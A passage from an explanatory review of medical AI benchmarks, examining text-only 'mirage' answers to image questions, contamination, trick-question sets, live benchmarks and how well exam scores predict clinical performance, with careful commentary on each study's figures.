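| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

Random guessing would score 20%. Four of the five models scored well above that without seeing images that the researchers considered essential. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to choose an answer.

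GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly when the options were shuffled. It may have memorised which letter was correct for some questions, but the drop is small and o4-mini's score did not fall.

Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect, reducing GPT-5's accuracy to exactly 20%. If GPT-5 had simply memorised the right diagnosis for each question, it could still have picked that diagnosis from among four new alternatives. The clue therefore seems to have been mostly in the original set of options, for example in how the wrong answers related to the right one. GPT-5 could also have seen the complete set in training and recognised it only as a whole.

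GPT-5's score without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9% when researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". A model that can rule out "unknown" has only four options left to guess from.

Asadi and colleagues showed how well a model that cannot take images as input can score by using such clues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a very large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

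Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the held-out questions. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Those patterns still worked on the held-out questions because they came from the same collection as the training questions. A shortcut in X-ray images likewise still works on a random split of the same hospital's data.

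The comparison with radiologists does not show who reads X-rays better, because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this type and the radiologists had learned on patients. The radiologists' lower score suggests that ReXVQA results depend more on familiarity with the question patterns than on reading the image.

### Being told to guess

Benchmark designers have long known that some image questions are answerable from the text. One common check is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this check with leaving out the image without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions in both conditions.

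GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Designers who screen questions by telling a model to guess will therefore probably keep questions that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro is an example, because its designers had removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table above still correctly answered between 45% and 50% of its questions without images.

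Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it responds as if an image were present, it also draws on patterns from similar questions in its training data and describes a picture to fit them. Their experiments support the second part of this explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. This would be expected if its training data included the benchmark's questions or others in the same style.

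The difference may have simpler explanations. The guessing prompt also mentioned a missing image and asked the model to write down its reasons, and either could have made the model more hesitant. The comparison used only one model, and the team acknowledges that its account of the mechanism is an inference.

### Filtering out the compromised questions

The team's remedy, B-Clean, first gives every model in a comparison the questions without their images, and without warning that the images are missing. It removes any question that at least one model answers correctly, then scores all the models on the remaining questions with images included. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark, leaving 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

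The filter discarded 77% and 74% of the questions in the two medical benchmarks, but many of those questions probably did need their images. If every question needed its image and the three models guessed independently among five options, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%. The filter would therefore discard about half of a sound benchmark, and more if it used more models. The actual losses are well above 49%, so some questions do contain clues to their answers.

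Accuracy on the remaining questions was lower, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, all questions | 61.5% | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| MicroVQA, filtered | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, all questions | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, filtered | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, all questions | 76.0% | 68.0% | 81.0% |
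| MMMU-Pro, filtered | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |

The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, but they ended up about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, which is too close to rank them. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

The filtered scores also don't measure a model's true ability to read images. The filter keeps only the questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, and these are likely to be harder or to have misleading text. Asadi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

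### Whether a model uses the image it has

If a model can answer a question without the image, the question contains clues to the answer. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a student who could guess the answer from the patient's history might change her mind after looking at the X-ray.

Scores on the filtered questions are evidence that models do use the images. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same text would score zero, because these are the questions it got wrong without the image. Answers vary somewhat from run to run, but luck can hardly explain 52.3% on MedXpertQA-MM or 72.8% on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA, however, the filtered scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing.

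In the stress test with replaced options, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the images and 90.9% with them on the same questions and options, and only the images can account for the difference. The new wrong options were apparently easy to rule out from the images. Gemini 3.0 Pro's average of 57% on RadLE's picture-only cases must also have come mostly from the images.

In a more demanding test, the Microsoft researchers replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with ones that made a different option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5% and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers and don't really interpret the images.

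A model that understood the image was expected to change its answer when the image was swapped, so the second score must count the option that fits the new image as correct. If so, the result is partly good news. GPT-5 answered 83.3% of the questions correctly before the swap and 51.7% after it, so it answered at least 35% correctly both times. It could do that only by changing its answer to fit the new image.

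The fall of 31.6 points has several possible causes. GPT-5 may have kept giving an answer it had memorised or one suggested by the text. The new images may have been harder to read than the originals, which a journal had chosen because they show the disease well. If the text still described the first patient, it may have conflicted with the new image, which would make a doctor hesitate too. Doctors' scores on the swapped questions would help separate these causes.

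In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. Their tests included replacing the original image with a plain grey one, cutting it into small squares and shuffling them, and removing it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Real | Grey | Shuffled | None |
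|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Rewarded for correct answers to text questions | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Rewarded for correct answers to image questions | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

The third model was trained on about 23,000 medical questions with images. Its accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than the starting model's with real images, but 20.3 points higher without images. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to use the image, because clues in the text can lead to the same reward. Some of the 20.3 points may come from the model answering more often when it has no image, since the gain was only 2.8 points when it was given a grey image.

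Zafar and colleagues built CORAL to change that incentive. During training, it earned one point for a correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when they swapped the image for a similar-looking one with a different recorded answer. CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the starting model's, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.75 to 12.5 points. But when the researchers shuffled the image, CORAL kept the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the starting model, so by that measure it was less sensitive to the image. Some training images came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, which could explain part of the accuracy gain.

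In a separate comparison of medical and general benchmarks, the researchers replaced images with look-alikes but still counted the original answers as correct. A model that followed the new image should therefore have lost many points. The models lost between 48 and 61 points on the general benchmarks but at most 6.5 on the medical ones, which suggests that they paid little attention to medical images.

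However, the researchers required only that the two look-alike images have different recorded answers, apparently not different answers to the same question. One X-ray could be labelled "yes" for a question about an enlarged heart and the other "no" for a question about a fracture, although both hearts are enlarged. Keeping the original answer would then be correct. The matching software gave some of the pairs used to train CORAL its maximum similarity score of 1.00. The models' scores also had less room to fall on medical questions, since even a grey image lowered the starting model's score by only 13 points.

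A model's explanation doesn't show whether it used the image. In one of the Italian questions, the correct answer was that the round shadows on a chest X-ray were electrodes stuck to the patient's skin. GPT-5-mini got this right with the X-ray. It also got it right with a blank image, and described the shadows as regularly spaced and lying over the body. Asadi and colleagues found that their text-only model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations in ReXVQA.

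### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in these studies, so the scores may not hold for current models. The newest models Asadi and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the stress tests and the Italian study used older ones.

But the older results give no reason to expect steady improvement. Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering fewer questions without images and more with them on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in one respect. GPT-4o usually refused to answer the 175 NEJM questions when the image was missing, whereas GPT-5 answered many of them correctly and so must have refused much less often. Asadi and colleagues also found that a newer version of a model can produce more mirages than an older one.

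Hospitals can also guard against this in existing models by adding software that asks the same question with and without the image and withholds the answer if the two replies are too similar. Asadi and colleagues report that a system of this kind for heart images, which they describe in a companion study, produced no mirages and remained as accurate as before, although the individual models inside it still produced them.

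## How far medical exam scores depend on the form of the question

The options of an image question can give away the answer even when the image is missing. Text questions also make the answer easier to find. In the MedQA case about the young man with painful urination, the examiner had already selected the relevant facts and added one or two misleading details. The candidate also knew that one of the four listed diagnoses was correct. A doctor who meets this patient learns about his trip only if she asks, and she has to think of the possible diagnoses herself.

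Blind guessing explains little of a high score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

On a four-option exam, a test-taker who knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 80%, and one who knows 95% will score about 96%. A model that can't name the disease but can rule out two of the four options will get about half of such questions right, compared with a quarter from random guessing.

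Warner and colleagues compared models' scores on four-option and five-option versions of Medbullets, a set of exam questions. The extra option is wrong, so it should not affect a model that knows the answer. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would drop from 70% to 68%. Some models, mostly small ones, dropped a lot. The team also shuffled the options, so the fifth option may not be the only cause.

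Models also rank differently on open-ended tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on Warner and colleagues' 19 benchmarks with fixed answers, many of them multiple-choice, but eighth of 12 models on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. The open-ended tasks also differ in content, and an OpenAI model helped to mark almost all of them, which may have favoured OpenAI's style of answer.

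Marking is a serious problem when a model answers in its own words. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) asked models for a ranked list of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists for MedQA scored 25.7% under one marking method and 78.5% under another, apparently because the second used a language model to recognise correct answers that were worded differently.

### "None of the other answers"

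Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step.

| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in questions |
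|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the case should score equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They read the drops in score as a sign of pattern matching.

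But the changed questions are harder in a way that has little to do with medicine. A model has to decide that every remaining option is bad enough to reject, rather than just find the best one. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and one of the wrong answers will still be the best of those left. This matters in practice, because the clinician did not confirm "none" as the right answer for 32 of the 100 questions. Models have probably also seen few exam questions where "none" was correct.

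People would presumably also lose some points on the changed questions. Nobody gave these questions to students or doctors, so the study can't show that a beginner would have handled them better than GPT-4o.

The sample is small, which matters most for DeepSeek-R1. Bedi and colleagues call its drop of six questions statistically significant. An exact version of their test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the model lost six questions and gained none, but 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one. Their margin of error, 2.7 to 18.9 points, seems to be based on 74 questions instead of 68, since both limits are whole multiples of 1/74. These problems are far too small to explain the larger drops.

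All six models were tested on the same odd format, so the differences between them are more informative than the drops themselves. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers trained to reason at length before answering, got 6 and 11 fewer questions right, while the other four got 18 to 26 fewer. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* notes that newer reasoning models such as GPT-5 were not tested and might do better.

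### Questions written to defeat a habit

People who have solved many similar problems sometimes apply the usual method when it no longer fits. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models.

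One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions usually leads to bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal. In a question about taking blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. In another, about a patient who appears unconscious, GPT-4o missed that the first step is to try to wake the patient. Other questions include a laboratory value just past the usual cut-off and a reason the cut-off doesn't apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information.

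Kim and colleagues included a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably be expected to answer it. Five physicians who had up to two hours for the test averaged 66%, compared with 52% for the best model, DeepSeek-R1, and 48% for o1.

The physicians did better than every model, but they also missed a third of the questions that their colleagues thought suitable for a new graduate. Most of the five physicians got the same 20 questions wrong. On nine of those, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 runs, and on eight it was right in four runs or fewer. Kim and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the questions were sound, because they think flawed questions would produce inconsistent answers. Ambiguous questions would, but a wrong answer key would cause a good candidate to be marked wrong every time. Their manual check of the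 eight questions that the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 both mostly missed is better evidence, and it found no systematic design fault.

Kim and colleagues admit that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. The 14-point gap between the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 therefore measures the difference in how easily trick questions mislead them, and is weak evidence of how often either would be wrong on an ordinary ward.

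The four best models in this study came out in 2024, except DeepSeek-R1, which came out at the start of 2025. Warner and colleagues later ran M-ARC on 61 models and found an average score of 36.8%. That average includes models with as few as 3 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the best models now outscore the physicians. They also found that the order of the answer options affected scores, as it did slightly for GPT-5 on image questions. Over three runs, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options and by 2 when they kept the order fixed. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 points with shuffling and 3 without.

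Newer models may be misled by the same kinds of question in a different way. *MedEinst* (2026) sorted the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on cases in which one piece of evidence should have changed the usual diagnosis. Some answers never mentioned the evidence, while others mentioned it but still gave the usual diagnosis. Advanced models such as GPT-5 sometimes invented a mechanism to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis, which resembles o1's forehead cuff.

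*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from four clinical inference tasks. Models failed the tasks even when they had the relevant knowledge, and the paper attributes the failures to their architecture, which it says larger models alone won't fix. The results of Bedi and colleagues cast doubt on the claim about architecture. DeepSeek-R1 shares much of its design with DeepSeek's ordinary models, so training alone can apparently make a model more robust.

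### Test questions in the training data

Kim and colleagues put the M-ARC questions online, so a high score from a later model could also come from contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so a model trained on a web page that gives a question followed by its answer learns that answer, whether or not it could have worked it out. MedQA is especially prone to contamination because its questions came from public websites. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

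One remedy is to write new questions in the old format. For *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind M-ARC, had six leading models write 50 difficult exam questions each. The same models voted on which questions were sound. A comparison with 206,578 public test items and documents found no copies or near-copies. The models then scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on all 300 questions.

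These scores suggest that memorised answers aren't the main reason for high exam results, but the method favours the models. It kept a question only if at least four of the six models rated it logically valid and medically acceptable, which probably removed some questions that would have confused them. The models averaged 98.3% on the 79 questions that all six gave top marks for accuracy.

Five board-certified physicians answered 90 of the questions and scored 85.6%, compared with 94.4% for the models as a group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The group score counted a question as correct if at least three of the six models got it right. The physicians scored 91.7% on questions that two of them answered, with a third settling disagreements, but only 73.3% on questions that one answered alone.

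Live benchmarks use cases that are newer than the model. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses recently published case reports and renews the set twice a year. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into a series of ten-option questions that follow the patient from arrival to later treatment, and 239 physicians checked the questions. The current set has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

The best of 26 models had a case accuracy of 35.7%. This sounds worse than it is if a case counts only when every question in it is answered correctly, as the name suggests. Cases have 4.69 questions on average, so a model that answered 80% of questions correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, would complete about 35% of cases. Chief physicians scored highest, while o3 and GPT-5 scored slightly higher than attending physicians, who are also fully trained. Since o3 wrote the questions, they may favor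 it over the other models. Journals also tend to publish unusual cases, which a beginner would not be expected to solve.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collect new cases every week from four online medical communities in English and Chinese. They turn the advice of a verified physician into a list of criteria, each with a weight between −10 and 10, and use a language model to check which ones an answer meets:

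score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Suppose a list gives 10 points for sending the patient to an emergency department, 5 for asking when the pain began, and 5 for advising against food, and subtracts 8 for recommending a harmful painkiller. An answer that sends the patient to an emergency department and advises against food but also recommends the painkiller scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35%. Negative totals count as zero.

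GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, at 39.2%. This score can't be compared with a pass mark, because one good physician would probably also leave out some of what another wrote.

Both teams found that models did worse on cases from after their training data ended. GPT-5's case accuracy on LiveClin was as high as 45.0% for older cases and nearly 10 points lower for newer ones. On LiveMedBench, 84% of the models did worse on newer cases. Yan and colleagues say this confirms widespread contamination, but a model can also do worse because medical advice has changed since its training, or because the new cases happen to be harder. In their own experiment, giving the models retrieved medical information recovered much of the loss, and on AusClinBench, attaching the current rule corrected most wrong answers. Both results fit outdated knowledge better than leaked answers.

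### What an exam rank predicts

The top medical exam scores are now too close together to show which models are better. According to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, 4.8 points more than GPT-4o, but its lead was about 26 points on the reasoning questions in the text part of MedXpertQA, a harder exam.

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) tested whether a model's exam score predicts how it does at clinical work. They compared 702 results for 85 language models, gathered from 168 studies, with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA was the best predictor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59.

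This statistic compares two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose the top five models on MedQA, in order, rank third, first, second, fifth and fourth on a clinical task. The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 8 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The exam separates the better three models from the weaker two, but a hospital that bought the model with the top exam score would get only the third-best model for the task.

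The ρ of 0.59 is a weighted average over many tasks, with results from only 3.6 models per task on average. With three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Kim and Yoon also estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them.

A bigger problem is that Kim and Yoon call the results real-world performance, although 78% came from vignettes, quizzes and board examinations, and 66% from multiple-choice questions. The correlation with MedQA was 0.76 for board examinations and 0.54 for vignettes, and it also varied by type of task.

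| Task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA scores thus predict scores on other exams well, but they are a poor predictor of how well a model reads clinical notes. Their correlation with performance in actual care is probably below 0.59. It is probably even lower among today's leading models, because the 85 models ranged from very weak to GPT-4o, and models that differ so much are easy to rank.

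BRIDGE, a benchmark from Mass General Brigham, tests the kind of task that MedQA scores predict worst. Its tasks include triage, extracting information and assigning billing codes, and they draw on health records, case reports and patient consultations in nine languages. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best of 95 models scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, although it scored as high as 92 on medical exams.

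The 47-point difference between the two scores has no clear meaning. Guessing earns 20% or 25% on a typical exam and almost nothing when a model has to choose among thousands of billing codes. Doctors may also disagree about the right answer to some tasks, in which case no one could get a perfect score. The 44.8% average could equally come from partly correct work on nearly all of the tasks, though Medical Economics concludes from it that the model handled fewer than half. Scores from doctors on both tests would make the comparison meaningful.

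Newer models also have trouble with questions about patients' electronic records. The answers to such questions in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) seem to fall into four classes: yes, no, not enough information, and ambiguous. Of 16 model setups, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.703, and GPT-5.4-mini the lowest, 0.549. They were only 0.055 apart on "yes" questions and 0.025 apart on "no" questions, but 0.226 and 0.310 apart on the other two classes. A licensing exam, where one option is always right, would not have shown most of this difference.

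### General models or medical ones

Researchers disagree about whether extra training on medicine produces a better clinical model, in large part because they compare medical models with different baselines. Warner and colleagues mostly compared them with the general models they were built from, and concluded that medical training helps. MedGemma 27B had a win rate (roughly how often a model beats the others) of 0.502, against 0.461 for its general model. Baichuan-M3 is a partial exception. It was slightly behind its general counterpart on benchmarks with fixed answers (0.598 against 0.603) but ahead on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

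The opposing evidence comes mostly from tasks that look less like exams and from comparisons with much larger models. On MR-Bench, GPT-5 scored 0.641, while the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a general one, scored 0.436. Some small medical models did worse than their own untuned versions, which *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* attributes to tuning data that comes largely from exams or artificial cases. Kim and Yoon also found no substantial advantage for medical models over general ones of similar size. On LiveMedBench, Baichuan-M3 scored 25.6%, well behind GPT-5.2 but ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 18.3%.

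For now, the largest general models therefore outperform at least the medical models in these tests. Medical training can still improve a model of a given size if it teaches more than how to pass exams. In an extreme example of training that didn't carry over, two versions of Meditron, a medical model with moderate scores on ordinary exams, scored close to 0% on M-ARC. They did worse than guessing because their responses drifted off topic.

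These comparisons leave out commercial tools that search guidelines and papers before answering. Such a tool could do better than a stronger general model that answers without searching, especially when the guidelines have recently changed.

*Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues against using benchmarks to decide whether a medical AI system is ready for patients, because they often reveal very little about this. It accepts them for developing methods and choosing candidate systems. Many systems with strong results on past data, including Epic's first sepsis model, have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. The paper calls for more prospective studies, which follow a system's use on new patients, and for policies that reward developers for running them.

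A low benchmark score can still justify rejecting a model. Meditron's near-zero score on M-ARC is reason enough not to try it on a ward, but a 96% score on MedQA justifies only further testing.

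## Reasoning from incomplete and changing information

Doctors on a ward learn the facts about a patient over hours, and each new fact may change their minds. Several research groups have tested language models on this kind of work, and their results seem to conflict.

### How far a finding should move a diagnosis

A finding's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it counts for or against a disease. It is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it. The ratio updates the odds:

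odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung, which is odds of 1:4. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 changes the odds to 5:4, a probability of about 56%. An irrelevant finding is equally common with and without a clot, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

Small mistakes at this step multiply. If someone treats three irrelevant details as if each had a ratio of 2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, which raises the estimate from 20% to 67%. The patient may then get a scan or a blood thinner because of details that should not have changed the estimate.

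### The script concordance test

Medical schools test this skill with the script concordance test. Each question gives a short vignette, a possible diagnosis or plan, and one new fact. The candidate answers on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), where 0 means no change. There is no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question, and in the usual scoring method a candidate earns

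credit = panellists who gave this answer / panellists who gave the most popular answer

If six of ten panellists choose 0, three choose +1 and one chooses −1, an answer of 0 earns full credit, +1 earns half, and −1 earns a sixth. The panellists would average only 77% on this question, so a score on such a test is not the percentage of correct answers, and 100% is not a realistic target.

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) collected 750 of these questions from ten medical datasets. The first version of their paper, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with the combined answers of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents.

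The journal NEJM AI published a larger version with ten models. The best model, o3, scored 67.8%, according to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an article in The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper. Overall, the models did about as well on this skill as first- or second-year medical students. Few studies in this field tested students, and this one doesn't show models failing where beginners succeed.

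The models' one conspicuous weakness was overreacting to irrelevant information. About 30% of the questions add a fact that should change nothing, and the models treated such facts as significant about 90% of the time. If all those answers earned zero, the loss would be 27 points, most of the gap between o3's score and a perfect one. The real loss must be smaller, because an answer of +1 often earns partial credit and o3 may have been misled less often than the other models.

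McCoy told The Gateway that models make mistakes "that not even a first-year medical student would make". That may be true of mistakes involving irrelevant details, but the article says only that human clinicians ignored such details, with no separate figure for first-year students. He also said the newer reasoning models were especially bad at this. The overall scores don't settle whether long reasoning hurts performance, since o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o and o3 scored higher.

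### Belief updating on real emergency notes

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to real patients. The benchmark includes 194 cases from emergency department notes at a large hospital. Each case starts with three to five possible diagnoses, then adds evidence in steps, such as a blood result or a scan. At every step, the model rates how much the evidence changes the likelihood of a diagnosis and ranks the whole list again. Two emergency physicians did the same independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

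The two physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings were closer, with a Spearman correlation of 0.766. The eight models' final rankings were compared with the physicians' consensus, and the correlations ranged from 0.443 for Phi-4, a small open model, to 0.634 for GPT-5.2. So the best model agreed with the physicians less than they agreed with each other, even though a consensus should be easier to match than one person's opinion.

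The models' accuracy fell as a case progressed, and Mehandru and colleagues suggest that early mistakes carried over into later steps. If so, a model should do better when it gets all the evidence at once. The table shows how often six of the models put the right diagnosis first, in percent.

| Model | All evidence at once | Evidence in steps | In steps, with physicians' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
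| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 61.9 | 70.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 | 68.0 | 79.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 85.1 |
| Phi-4 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 77.3 |

All the models except Phi-4, seven of the eight, did better when the evidence came in steps, so working through a case in sequence doesn't seem to be what limits most of them.

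The last column is also hard to interpret because the models were given the physicians' reasons for each rating, and those reasons can reveal the answer. One example in the paper ends by calling a lung clot the least likely diagnosis. Mehandru and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the models lack structure in their reasoning and not just medical knowledge, but they acknowledge that the reasons may have helped partly by pointing to the diagnosis that mattered.

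*ER-Reason* offers some support for McCoy's remark about reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its estimate on 737 of 787 items with extended reasoning, compared with 418 without it. But GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer changes with extended reasoning (323) than without it (354), so long reasoning alone doesn't make a model react to everything.

In a separate part of the benchmark, models had to give the final diagnosis as a billing code. The best model matched the recorded code for 39.9% of patients and the broader disease category for 45.1%. The paper describes this as predicting the wrong diagnosis more than half the time, which is too harsh, because two doctors who agree about a patient may still choose different codes. No doctors or trainees attempted this task for comparison.

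### Models that have to request the tests

In all of these tests, someone else decides which facts the model sees. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether models could gather the facts themselves. It used the records of 2,400 emergency patients at a Boston hospital who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In one version of the test, the model received the whole record, and in the other it started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans.

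| Model | Whole record supplied | Model requests the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Doctors did much better than the models on a sample of 80 patients with the relevant information supplied. The German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior American hospital doctor scored 92.5%, while the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors' average. The doctors were not tested on the harder version.

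The models often settled on a diagnosis too early. WizardLM asked for a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although every guideline calls for one. The models also had trouble with results that needed no medical knowledge to read. When the prompt gave a laboratory value next to its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low values as low. Hager and colleagues write that anyone who can handle numbers should get all of these right. They didn't test this on people, but it is very probably true.

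Changing the order of the examination, the blood tests and the scans moved Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Under the formula for odds, the order should not matter, because multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same result. Llama 2 Chat was also 21.6 points more accurate on pancreatitis when it received only the history and the blood tests than when it received everything.

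These models are all based on Llama 2 because the data rules at the time barred researchers from sending patient records to OpenAI or Google. The results are now out of date, and two studies from November 2026 show how much has changed.

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, built a larger test from the same hospital's records, with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases (*MIMIC-Note-Extract*, 2026). Models must specify each test or examination they request, such as a troponin test for heart damage or an examination of the abdomen. The larger models got 82% to 88% of the diagnoses right, and the smallest, Qwen3.5 2B, got 51.3%. Reasoning before answering helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but hurt Qwen3.6.

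In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. Three were language models that could request findings, and they scored 86.1% (GPT-OSS-120B), 89.9% (GLM-5) and 91.7% (Claude Sonnet 5). The fourth, the team's own system, uses JEV, one of the decision models that Freyer and colleagues tried on MedQA. It scored 86.5% and took about two seconds per patient, while the others took over 90 seconds. Rewording the questions, reordering the options or reformatting the record changed its accuracy by no more than 2.1 points.

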